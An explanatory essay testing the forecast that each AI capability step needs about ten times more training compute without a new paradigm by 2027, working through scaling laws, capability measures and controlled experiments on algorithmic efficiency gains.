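# Whether AI progress needs about ten times more training compute per capability step if no new learning paradigm emerges by 2027

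## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are the programs behind AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers have made them more capable partly by spending more computation on training and partly by getting more out of the same computation. One forecast is that if nobody finds a fundamentally better way to train AI systems by 2027, each further step in capability will need about ten times more training compute than the step before. The forecast has no single author. It combines different people's views on how models improve and how long the supply of money, chips and electricity can keep growing, so its wording must be made more precise before evidence can count for or against it.

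### How developers train a model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and code, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training program starts with random internal settings, then repeatedly compares the model's probabilities with the text that actually followed, computes a score called the loss, and adjusts the settings to make the real text more probable (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*).

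The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take some made-up probabilities: after "I", a model gives "really" 0.05; it then gives "like" 0.20 and "chocolate" 0.01. The loss on the three predicted words is

−(ln 0.05 + ln 0.20 + ln 0.01) / 3 = (3.00 + 1.61 + 4.61) / 3 ≈ 3.07

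A lower score is better. A model that gave each word twice the probability would score 2.38, since doubling a probability always takes 0.69 off its negative logarithm. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from roughly 37% to 40%. Scores for successive generations can therefore differ by less than 0.1.

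After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers spent 100 times more compute on pretraining than on everything after it until about September 2024. Then they learned to use RL at scale to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Those steps take inference compute, the compute a finished model uses each time it answers.

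Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, follows the usual convention of counting only the final training run, which leaves out much of the compute a developer uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for its flagship model probably got smaller. It is also unclear how to count a large model that writes training data for a small one. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports from a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Yet Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it.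 A forecast about "training compute" could therefore be wrong for final runs but right for a developer's total.

### Effective compute and what would count as a paradigm

Better methods and better data reduce the compute needed for a given result. Effective compute combines these gains with the compute used by multiplying the number of operations performed by the efficiency gained since a reference date. A run of 10^25 operations with methods three times as efficient as the reference counts as 3 × 10^25.

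A learning paradigm, in the sense the forecast needs, is something stronger than an efficiency gain, and a toy formula makes the difference plain. Suppose a model's score on some test rises by *b* points whenever compute *C* goes up tenfold:

score = a + b · log₁₀(C)

If researchers find a method that reduces the compute needed for any given score by a constant factor *k*, the score becomes a + b · log₁₀(kC). The line moves up by b · log₁₀(k), so the same compute produces a better model. But the slope has not changed, so gaining another *b* points still takes ten times as much compute. A new paradigm would change *b*. If it doubled *b*, gaining the same number of points would take about 3.2 times (√10) as much compute instead of ten times.

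Some improvements fall between these cases. If a method saves more compute on large runs than on small ones, *k* grows with *C*, and the line gets steeper as well as higher, even if nobody has announced a new paradigm.

### Four claims in one

The forecast bundles four claims, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right.

The claim about training compute is that each capability step requires ten times as much as the step before. Under the toy formula, this is neither right nor wrong until someone defines the size of a step, because every multiple of compute corresponds to some number of points. Multiplying compute by 10 adds *b* points, multiplying it by 3.2 adds half as many, and multiplying it by 100 adds twice as many. If the claim is right, three steps in a row require a thousandfold increase in compute.

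Another part of the claim is that the tenfold increase must come from physical compute, meaning more chips running for longer. This could be false even if each capability step does need ten times more effective compute. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a little over two years of research would increase effective compute tenfold without a larger training run. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks gains in compute efficiency have mattered more to the recent acceleration than absolute compute. But progress in methods may partly depend on physical compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some algorithms may only pay off, or only be discovered, at larger scales. If much of the progress in methods is of that kind, it would slow down once training runs stopped growing, and physical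 compute would matter more than this calculation suggests.

The forecast also claims that only a new paradigm could reduce the compute needed per capability step. Methods whose compute savings grow with scale are the obvious challenge to this claim. The forecast could also fail if a new paradigm enabled abilities that the old one never reached but still needed at least as much compute per step.

People pick 2027 because several things behind recent growth may run short around then, including money, power, data and room to enlarge the RL stage, whose growth rate Epoch AI in September 2025 thought unsustainable for much more than a year. It is also the earliest year that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, named for a possible "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, in the post that overfeed.news summarizes. The relation between compute and capability does not change on a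 calendar date, and a paradigm found in 2029 would reduce the compute needed per capability step as much as one found in 2027. The date matters because it affects how long developers would have to keep scaling compute at the old rate and whether they could afford to.

### Where "tenfold" comes from, and why it proves nothing by itself

The tenfold figure comes from the way OpenAI names its models. In a podcast on the training of GPT-4.5, which Thompson dates to April 11, 2025, a member of the team described "the convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment", according to Lockwood's transcript. Epoch AI's estimates match this convention up to GPT-4, with each whole generation using around 100 times the training compute of the last. Half a generation therefore means a tenfold increase, because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of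 OpenAI, wrote that GPT-4.5 had 10 times more pretraining compute than GPT-4, in notes quoted by Willison (2025) in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. He found the improvement real but hard to point to. OpenAI came close to stating the forecast's link between compute and capability when it wrote at the model's launch that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* takes this line as a hint of the tenfold increase.

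On this usage, a step is half a GPT number, which is a tenfold increase in compute. Every step therefore takes ten times more compute than the last, whether the models get much better, slightly better or worse. The statement is true by definition, so it carries no information about AI.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Someone who believes each capability step needs ten times more compute could reply that GPT-5 was not a real step and did not deserve its number, but that would make the claim true by definition. If they instead accept that GPT-5 was a step because it was better, then at least one step came with no increase in compute for the final training run. The second answer allows the claim to be tested, but it requires a measure of "better" that does not refer to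 compute.

Measuring in effective compute does not remove the circularity. Researchers estimate efficiency gains from how much less compute now produces the same result. If they also attribute every unexplained improvement to efficiency, the claim that each step needs ten times more effective compute becomes as unfalsifiable as the naming rule.

### Three measures of capability that do not depend on compute

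Pretraining loss is the cleanest candidate, and it is what scaling laws, the fitted formulas linking loss to compute, were built to predict. Its main fault is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results, as 机器之心 reports. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as it did at the public frontier as a whole (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%). Loss also depends on the test text and on how a developer cuts text into tokens, so figures from different laboratories are not comparable. It is also hard to interpret, since, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, says in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, nobody predicted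 which abilities would appear at which loss.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures finished models by their benchmark scores. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability number, much like a chess player's Elo rating, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, from near zero when its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty to near 100% when it is far above. Fitting all the scores together places every model on one scale, even if two models never took the same test. The index includes gains from RL and longer thinking, which is an advantage over loss, but a higher ECI doesn't show which stage of training produced the improvement. The statistical model sets the spacing of the scale, so ten points at the bottom need not represent the same amount of improvement as ten points at the top.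 The index also leaves out abilities that no benchmark covers.

The time horizon has a more intuitive unit, the time a human expert needs to complete a task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates this time for each of a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the human labor a model can replace. It is often mistaken for how long a model can work by itself, a belief METR (2026) has corrected. A natural capability step on this scale is a doubling.

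Measurements at the top of that scale have been imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff thought useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work inside companies seems even harder for models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with records of real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long.

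A tenfold increase in compute need not produce the same progress on all three scales. The same pair of models could show a steady drop in loss, a shrinking gain in ECI and several doublings of time horizon.

### Whether the new paradigm has already arrived

People who accept everything above can still disagree about whether reasoning models count as a new learning paradigm, and so about whether the forecast's condition holds. When GPT-4.5 came out, Fortune (2025) described it as the last model OpenAI would build with its old pretraining method, and the end of an era. In its roadmap, which Thompson reproduces, OpenAI made the narrower claim that GPT-4.5 would be its "last non-chain-of-thought model". In its launch announcement, OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning as two approaches to scaling that would complement each other. That wording supports the view that reasoning is a second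 way to turn compute into capability, but not the view that scaling pretraining was over.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the case against a new paradigm. Pachocki argues that the methods applied to modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of data. On this view, RL would be a better way to use what pretraining provides.

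The best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and RL. But faster progress over time doesn't establish a new paradigm in the toy formula's sense, which is a change in how much capability a given amount of compute produces. The speed-up could have come entirely from developers increasing RL compute very fast from a very low base. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have had a single speed-up of about twofold, at different times, with steady progress before and after. That looks more like each company adopting a technique once than like a process that keeps accelerating.

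Epoch AI's rough cost figures suggest why the question is so hard to settle. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling the post-training added $4 million, while tripling the pretraining added $400 million. Tripling the post-training was at least as useful, so capability steps were extremely cheap for a while. Once post-training becomes a large part of the budget, a further tripling costs about as much as scaling did before. The cheap period can therefore be read as a new paradigm or as a large saving that developers could collect only once.

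The forecast's meaning depends on whether reasoning training counts as a new paradigm. If it does, and "new" means new since GPT-4, then the condition already failed in 2024 and the forecast predicts nothing. If it doesn't, the gains since 2024 happened inside the old paradigm, and defenders of the forecast have to explain how GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. The forecast still poses an open question if pretraining and large-scale RL together count as the current paradigm: how much training compute will a capability step need if no successor to the pair appears by 2027? Answering it requires evidence from models trained in both ways, which have existed only since late 2024, and for much of that time RL still used relatively little compute.

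## What scaling laws say a tenfold increase in compute buys

Scaling laws are the oldest quantitative evidence on the effects of increasing compute. To derive one, researchers train dozens or hundreds of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's pretraining loss, and fit a formula to the results. Developers then use the formula to plan runs that they can afford only once. The formula predicts only loss, so estimating capability from loss is a separate problem.

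### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on up to 23 billion tokens. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget *C*, the loss *L* followed

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% cut. The model's shape hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Taken literally, the formula implies that the loss would approach zero as compute grew. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not happen, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but they saw no sign of the curve flattening in their data.

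Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. Their formula has a floor and treats model size *N* and number of training tokens *D* separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly random. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. More compute can reduce only these last two terms, which together make up the reducible loss.

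The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the colors of the dots in a published plot, then fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had averaged the errors where it should have summed them, and so it stopped too early. The confidence intervals had been a warning sign, since intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper had also rounded β in a way that made its predictions worse. The two sets of constants, with Hoffmann's unrounded, are:

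| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

### A worked example

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model means fewer tokens. Replacing *D* with C/(6N) in the formula and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives the best split:

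α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At the best split, then, the two penalties stay in a fixed proportion however large the budget is. Solving for model size and data gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

and putting these back into the penalties shows that both shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

With Hoffmann's constants, γ = (0.3392 × 0.2849) / (0.3392 + 0.2849) ≈ 0.155. Since 10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 30% of what remains. The corrected constants give γ ≈ 0.178 and a cut of 34%. Four budgets, each ten times the last, work out as follows:

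| Compute (operations) | Reducible loss, Hoffmann | Total loss, Hoffmann | Reducible loss, Besiroglu | Total loss, Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.207 | 1.900 | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10^25 | 0.145 | 1.838 | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 0.101 | 1.795 | 0.063 | 1.880 |
| 10^27 | 0.071 | 1.764 | 0.042 | 1.859 |

Each time compute grows by a given factor, reducible loss falls by the same proportion, but the absolute cuts get smaller. In the Hoffmann columns, they are about 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03.

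Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 applies to the total loss, while Hoffmann's 0.155 applies only to the reducible part, which a tenfold increase in compute cuts by 30%. At 10^20 operations, which is inside the range of Hoffmann's experiments, about a third of the predicted loss is reducible, so the total falls by 10%, close to the 11% in Kaplan's law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reconciles the exponents in the same way, finding that a power law without a floor has an exponent of about 0.05 when fitted to Hoffmann's data. By 10^24 operations, only about a ninth of the loss is reducible, and the same 30% cut lowers the total by just 3%. Extrapolating a power law without a floor from small runs would therefore overstate how much a tenfold increase improves large ones.

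The formula also gives the best way to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues read Kaplan's law as requiring a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data for each tenfold increase in compute. They found instead that the two should grow about equally, by roughly √10, or 3.2 times each. The corrected constants give nearly the same split, with 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens. A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs about ten times the text and a hundred times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a trillion-parameter model needs 21 trillion tokens and a ten-trillion-parameter model needs 216 trillion.

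The returns to compute fall quickly if a developer cannot find more text. Suppose a developer starts from a well-balanced run of 10^24 operations and puts all further compute into training larger models on the same data. With Hoffmann's constants, the next three tenfold increases in compute remove 25%, 15% and 8% of the remaining reducible loss, instead of 30% each time, because the part of the loss due to limited data stays the same.

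Many developers deliberately depart from the best split. The corrected law recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use trains a smaller model on much more text, because a small model is cheaper to run. If the developer keeps the same higher ratio at every scale, each run has a higher loss than the best split would give, but a tenfold increase in compute still removes about a third of the reducible loss.

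### Why ten is not special

Reducible loss falls smoothly as compute grows, with no threshold at a tenfold increase. Multiplying compute by *m* leaves a fraction m^(−γ) of the reducible loss. With γ = 0.155, doubling compute removes 10% of it, a tenfold increase removes 30% and a hundredfold increase removes 51%.

The formula supports part of the forecast. If a capability step means removing 30% of the reducible loss, each step requires ten times as much compute as the one before, as long as the law holds. In the toy formula, the score is −log₁₀(L − E) and the slope *b* is 0.155.

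But a step could just as well mean a fixed drop in loss, say 0.05. Starting from 10^24 operations with Hoffmann's constants, the first such step multiplies the compute needed by 6, the second by 12, the third by 60 and the fourth by about a million. A fifth is impossible because it would take the loss below the lowest loss the formula allows. So even when loss is the only measure, whether each step needs the same multiple of compute depends on how a step is defined.

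### How firm the 30% is

The figure of 30% depends on the floor, and the data do not determine the floor well. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show this with a small change to Hoffmann's formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When *k* is 1, this is Hoffmann's law. When it is below 1, model size and data interact, and growing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, found such an interaction across their data, and the new formula predicted the loss of unseen models better. The best split follows from the same algebra as before, but the compute exponent becomes k · αβ/(α+β). Putting in their fitted constants gives very different returns from the same training runs:

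| Training runs | Formula | Fitted floor E | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, a published set | Hoffmann's | 0.45 | 25% |
| Farseer | with interaction | 0.03 | 15% |
| Meta's own set | Hoffmann's | 1.75 | 31% |
| Meta's own set | with interaction | 1.14 | 21% |

The percentages differ so much because each is a share of a different amount. With a low floor, more of the loss counts as reducible, so a tenfold increase in compute removes a smaller share of it than with a high floor. The two descriptions nearly agree for models of the sizes tested but diverge for larger ones. Videau and colleagues warn against reading their near-zero floor as real, because none of their runs were large enough for the loss to level off. If the floor is low, absolute gains shrink by only 15% to 20% with each tenfold increase, and scaling would keep lowering the loss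 for much longer than Hoffmann's constants imply.

Other refits give results closer to the original. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) analyzed Hoffmann's data with a small neural network instead of Hoffmann's formula and got γ = 0.16, or a 31% cut. They prefer the network because it predicted held-out runs better and because the formula has no theoretical basis.

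Extrapolation increases the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for every version of Hoffmann's formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in each set, these versions disagreed about the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, or roughly one to two tenfold steps. Part of the disagreement arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit, but on synthetic data two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

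Tests of scaling-law predictions have had mixed results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to low-compute runs, tested it on runs with up to 50 times more compute, and judged it "not a great predictive model". By contrast, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of a series of open models, reports a forecast that the team registered before training its largest model. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that training run and came within 0.2% of its final loss. By Hoffmann's constants, an error that small corresponds to about a 10% difference in compute. Marin followed one fixed recipe from the smallest model to the largest, whereas developers of commercial models usually change their data and methods between generations. A well-made scaling law can evidently predict the loss of much larger runs,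 but a close fit to small runs does not show which laws will do so.

### From loss to capability

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. An early example is Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues used to test their scaling law. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. With Hoffmann's constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla and 1.97 for Gopher, a difference of 2.4%. Yet on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The gains were uneven, with Chinchilla doing better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four.

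Loss is an imperfect measure of capability, partly because it averages over all tokens, and some tokens matter more than others. If one token in a thousand decides whether a solution is right, and a better model raises the probability of getting that token right from 1% to 50%, the average loss falls by only 0.004. That is less than a tenth of the drop from a tenfold increase in compute at 10^24 operations, yet the model goes from nearly useless to useful on that kind of problem. Slightly better guesses at the names and dates in every news article could lower the loss more without making the model more useful.

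Benchmarks also have their own curves. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple and fitted accuracy directly to compute. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the share *Q* of questions answered correctly followed

−log Q = A/C^α

with different constants for each of twelve benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests they first subtracted the score that guessing would earn. The same curve would arise if a problem took many steps, all of which had to be right, and the chance of error at each step fell as a power of compute.

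With an exponent of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, successive tenfold increases in compute would raise the share of problems a model solves from 5% to 22%, 47%, 69%, 83% and 91%. The second increase adds 25 points and the fifth only 8, though the same formula applies throughout. At low levels of compute, gains can fail to show up in benchmark scores. Marin reports that below about 10^21 operations its models' scores stay near chance, even while the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly.

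Krajewski and colleagues predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about two percentage points on average. Their result shows that capability is more predictable than critics had thought, but it does not give a general figure for the compute a capability step requires, because that amount differs between benchmarks and changes as models improve.

### The scaling paradox

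In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that halving the loss from 6 to 3 in Kaplan's graph takes a million times more compute (2^20, since the exponent is one twentieth). If accuracy means one divided by the loss, compute must rise as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would normally call a method that scales this way impractical. Yet AI improved impressively over the same years, and the people who knew the curves best were the keenest to invest. Ord's explanation is that returns on compute were poor but predictable, and that there was enormous room to spend more.

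The millionfold figure is the least secure number in the argument. It is the increase in compute needed to halve total loss under a scaling law with no floor. In an interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord gives the same figure for halving "the amount of this error that's remaining". If remaining error means reducible loss, as it does in Hoffmann's formula, halving it takes about 90 times more compute with the original constants and about 50 times with the corrected ones. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on how accuracy is measured. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, a fall in loss from 6 to 3 doubles it. If accuracy is the typical probability given to the correct token, the same fall raises it from 0.25% to 5%, a twentyfold improvement.

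These corrections don't change the core of the argument. Each halving still takes fifty times more compute, which is a very large increase, and the floor makes total loss even harder to reduce. Ord makes this point about Hoffmann's curve, which bends away from a straight power law in the unfavorable direction. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he describes the pattern as steady gains from exponentially increasing inputs, and predicts appreciable slowing in 2027 and later.

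Ord accepts the main reply, which is that the value of an improvement need not be proportional to the drop in loss. A developer deciding whether to raise a training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion wants to know whether the better model will bring in another $9 billion, and a 0.05 drop in loss does not answer that. If revenue rises faster than cost, each larger run can pay for the next. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a response on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility of thresholds in compute spent on answering. A $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, though the author says they don't know whether this is true.

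This reply gives a reason why developers might keep paying for tenfold increases in compute, but it doesn't make those increases any smaller. The next few steps could be worth buying even if the forecast is right that each needs ten times more compute.

### Lowering the curve and steepening it

The toy formula's distinction between raising the line and steepening it carries over to L = E + K · C^(−γ), where a better method can change *K* or γ. A method that makes every operation count three times gives

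L = E + K · (3C)^(−γ)

With γ = 0.155, reducible loss is 16% lower at every budget, but the next 30% cut still takes a tenfold increase in compute.

If a method instead doubles γ, the compute savings grow with scale. If the old and new methods perform equally well at some budget, the new one saves a factor of 10 at ten times that budget and a factor of 100 at a hundred times. Below the budget where they match, the new method does worse, so a developer who tested it only in small experiments might discard it.

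Hoffmann's contribution is an exception to Ord's claim that improvements in algorithms have so far been of the constant kind, though many others may fit it. If developers had kept to Kaplan's split, data would have grown only as C^0.27. By Hoffmann's formula, the penalty for limited data would then have come to dominate, falling as C^(−0.27 × 0.285), or C^(−0.077). Each tenfold increase in compute would eventually have removed 16% of the reducible loss instead of 30%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) works through the same comparison and finds that, for large budgets, the compute saved by switching to Hoffmann's split is close to a power law in compute. Developers reduced the compute needed for each step by changing the proportions of model and data, without a new learning paradigm. They can make that correction only once, because changing the split again after it is optimal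 brings no further gain.

Nobody knows whether γ can go higher still, because there is no settled account of what determines it. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models on sequences of varying complexity, from random walks on a graph to real text, and found power laws at every level. The exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 on text generated by a simple word-pair model to about 0.5 on text generated by a two-layer language model, so it depends on what the model has to learn. In preliminary tests on real text, the exponent also varied with how the network was set up, from about 0.35 under one setup to 0.5 under another. These models had only two to four layers, and the effect may not last at scale. Ord takes the human mind, which learns without an internet's worth of text, as evidence that far better scaling is possible.

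Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the compute term *C* in a scaling law stands for an abstract amount of work and leaves out most of how hardware and software carry it out. The practical burden of diminishing returns on developers therefore depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent, and it can change even if the exponent does not improve.

Small changes in slope would be easy to miss. If a method raised γ by a tenth, the compute needed for a 30% cut would fall from 10 times to about 8. The saving relative to the old method would grow by only 26% with each tenfold increase in scale. Over the one or two tenfold increases that many experiments cover, this growth is hard to distinguish from a constant saving, but over six the saving would grow fourfold.

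## Controlled experiments on how much compute better methods and data save

Comparing slopes using released models is hard because developers change methods, data and compute together. In a controlled experiment, researchers train small models that differ in only one respect and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. The ratio between the two amounts is the compute efficiency gain. Researchers can repeat the comparison at several scales to see whether the gain stays constant or grows with compute.

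### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had reduced the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They compared many published models, so their estimate did not show which improvements had produced the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to rebuild the total from its parts. They began with ablations, which undo one improvement in a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. They tested a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the network design that today's language models share, and set the target loss at 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach.

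| Improvement | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the signals before each layer's main operation, not after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, an update rule that adapts to each parameter, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each token's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each update | under 1.05× |

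These gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements at once to recreate a Transformer like those of 2017. Multiplying the separate estimates for the four improvements gives 3.55×, but the measured difference was only 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse than it did in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines alone have improved.

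All the changes tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, gave a combined gain of 7.9×. Other studies suggest further gains of about 2× from mixture of experts (a design in which only a small part of the network handles each token), 3× from better data and 1.6× from better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives 76×, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

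### Two designs with different slopes

All of those measurements came from very small runs. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some gains were larger in big ones, so they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer relates each token to all the earlier ones in parallel. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million, and the team tuned the learning rate for each design separately. They then fitted the reducible loss to compute, with the floor fixed at 1.9:

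L − 1.9 = A · C^(−γ)

The last two columns below follow from their fitted constants. The final column shows the factor by which each design must increase compute to cut reducible loss by the same proportion as a modern Transformer does with a tenfold increase.

| Design | A | γ | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | Compute for the same step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14.3% | 24× |
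| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 | 18.5% | 11× |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19.3% | 10× |

Changing the design cut the compute multiplier for this step from 24 to 11. The later refinements that the team tested save compute but hardly change the slope, lowering the multiplier only from 11 to 10.

Because the curves have different slopes, the Transformer's advantage depends on scale. Setting the two reducible losses equal and solving for the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute gives

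gain ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) · C^0.388

where *C* is the compute used to train the Transformer. The gain is about 6 at 10^15 operations and 91 at 10^18, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a large run in 2023. At that scale they credit the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with 352×, Hoffmann's way of dividing compute between model size and data with 3.7×, and all the constant improvements combined with 2.6×. The total is about 3,360× in their November 2026 revision, down from 6,930× in the version they presented at the machine learning conference ICML earlier that year. The revised total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which they think could come from data selection, better tokenizers, errors in their slopes or many small innovations they did not test.

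Because the gains multiply, their shares must be calculated using logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the revised total, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. The combined share of the two changes hardly moved between versions, even though the total gain halved.

The total depends heavily on the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes. If that difference were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. Anson Ho, lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better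 settings might narrow the gap. Ho still thinks the study is meaningful evidence that the gains depend on scale, and he concludes that almost all existing estimates of progress in AI software, which would include his own, were misleading about where the gains came from.

### How one old improvement can look like steady progress

Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to Transformers when its largest run uses 10^18 operations, and then never changes its methods again. It keeps building larger clusters, and its training runs grow tenfold every two years. The fitted curves give the following gains:

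| Year | Compute (operations) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the year-0 Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 91× | 1× |
| 2 | 10^19 | 223× | 1× |
| 4 | 10^20 | 544× | 1× |
| 6 | 10^21 | 1,330× | 1× |

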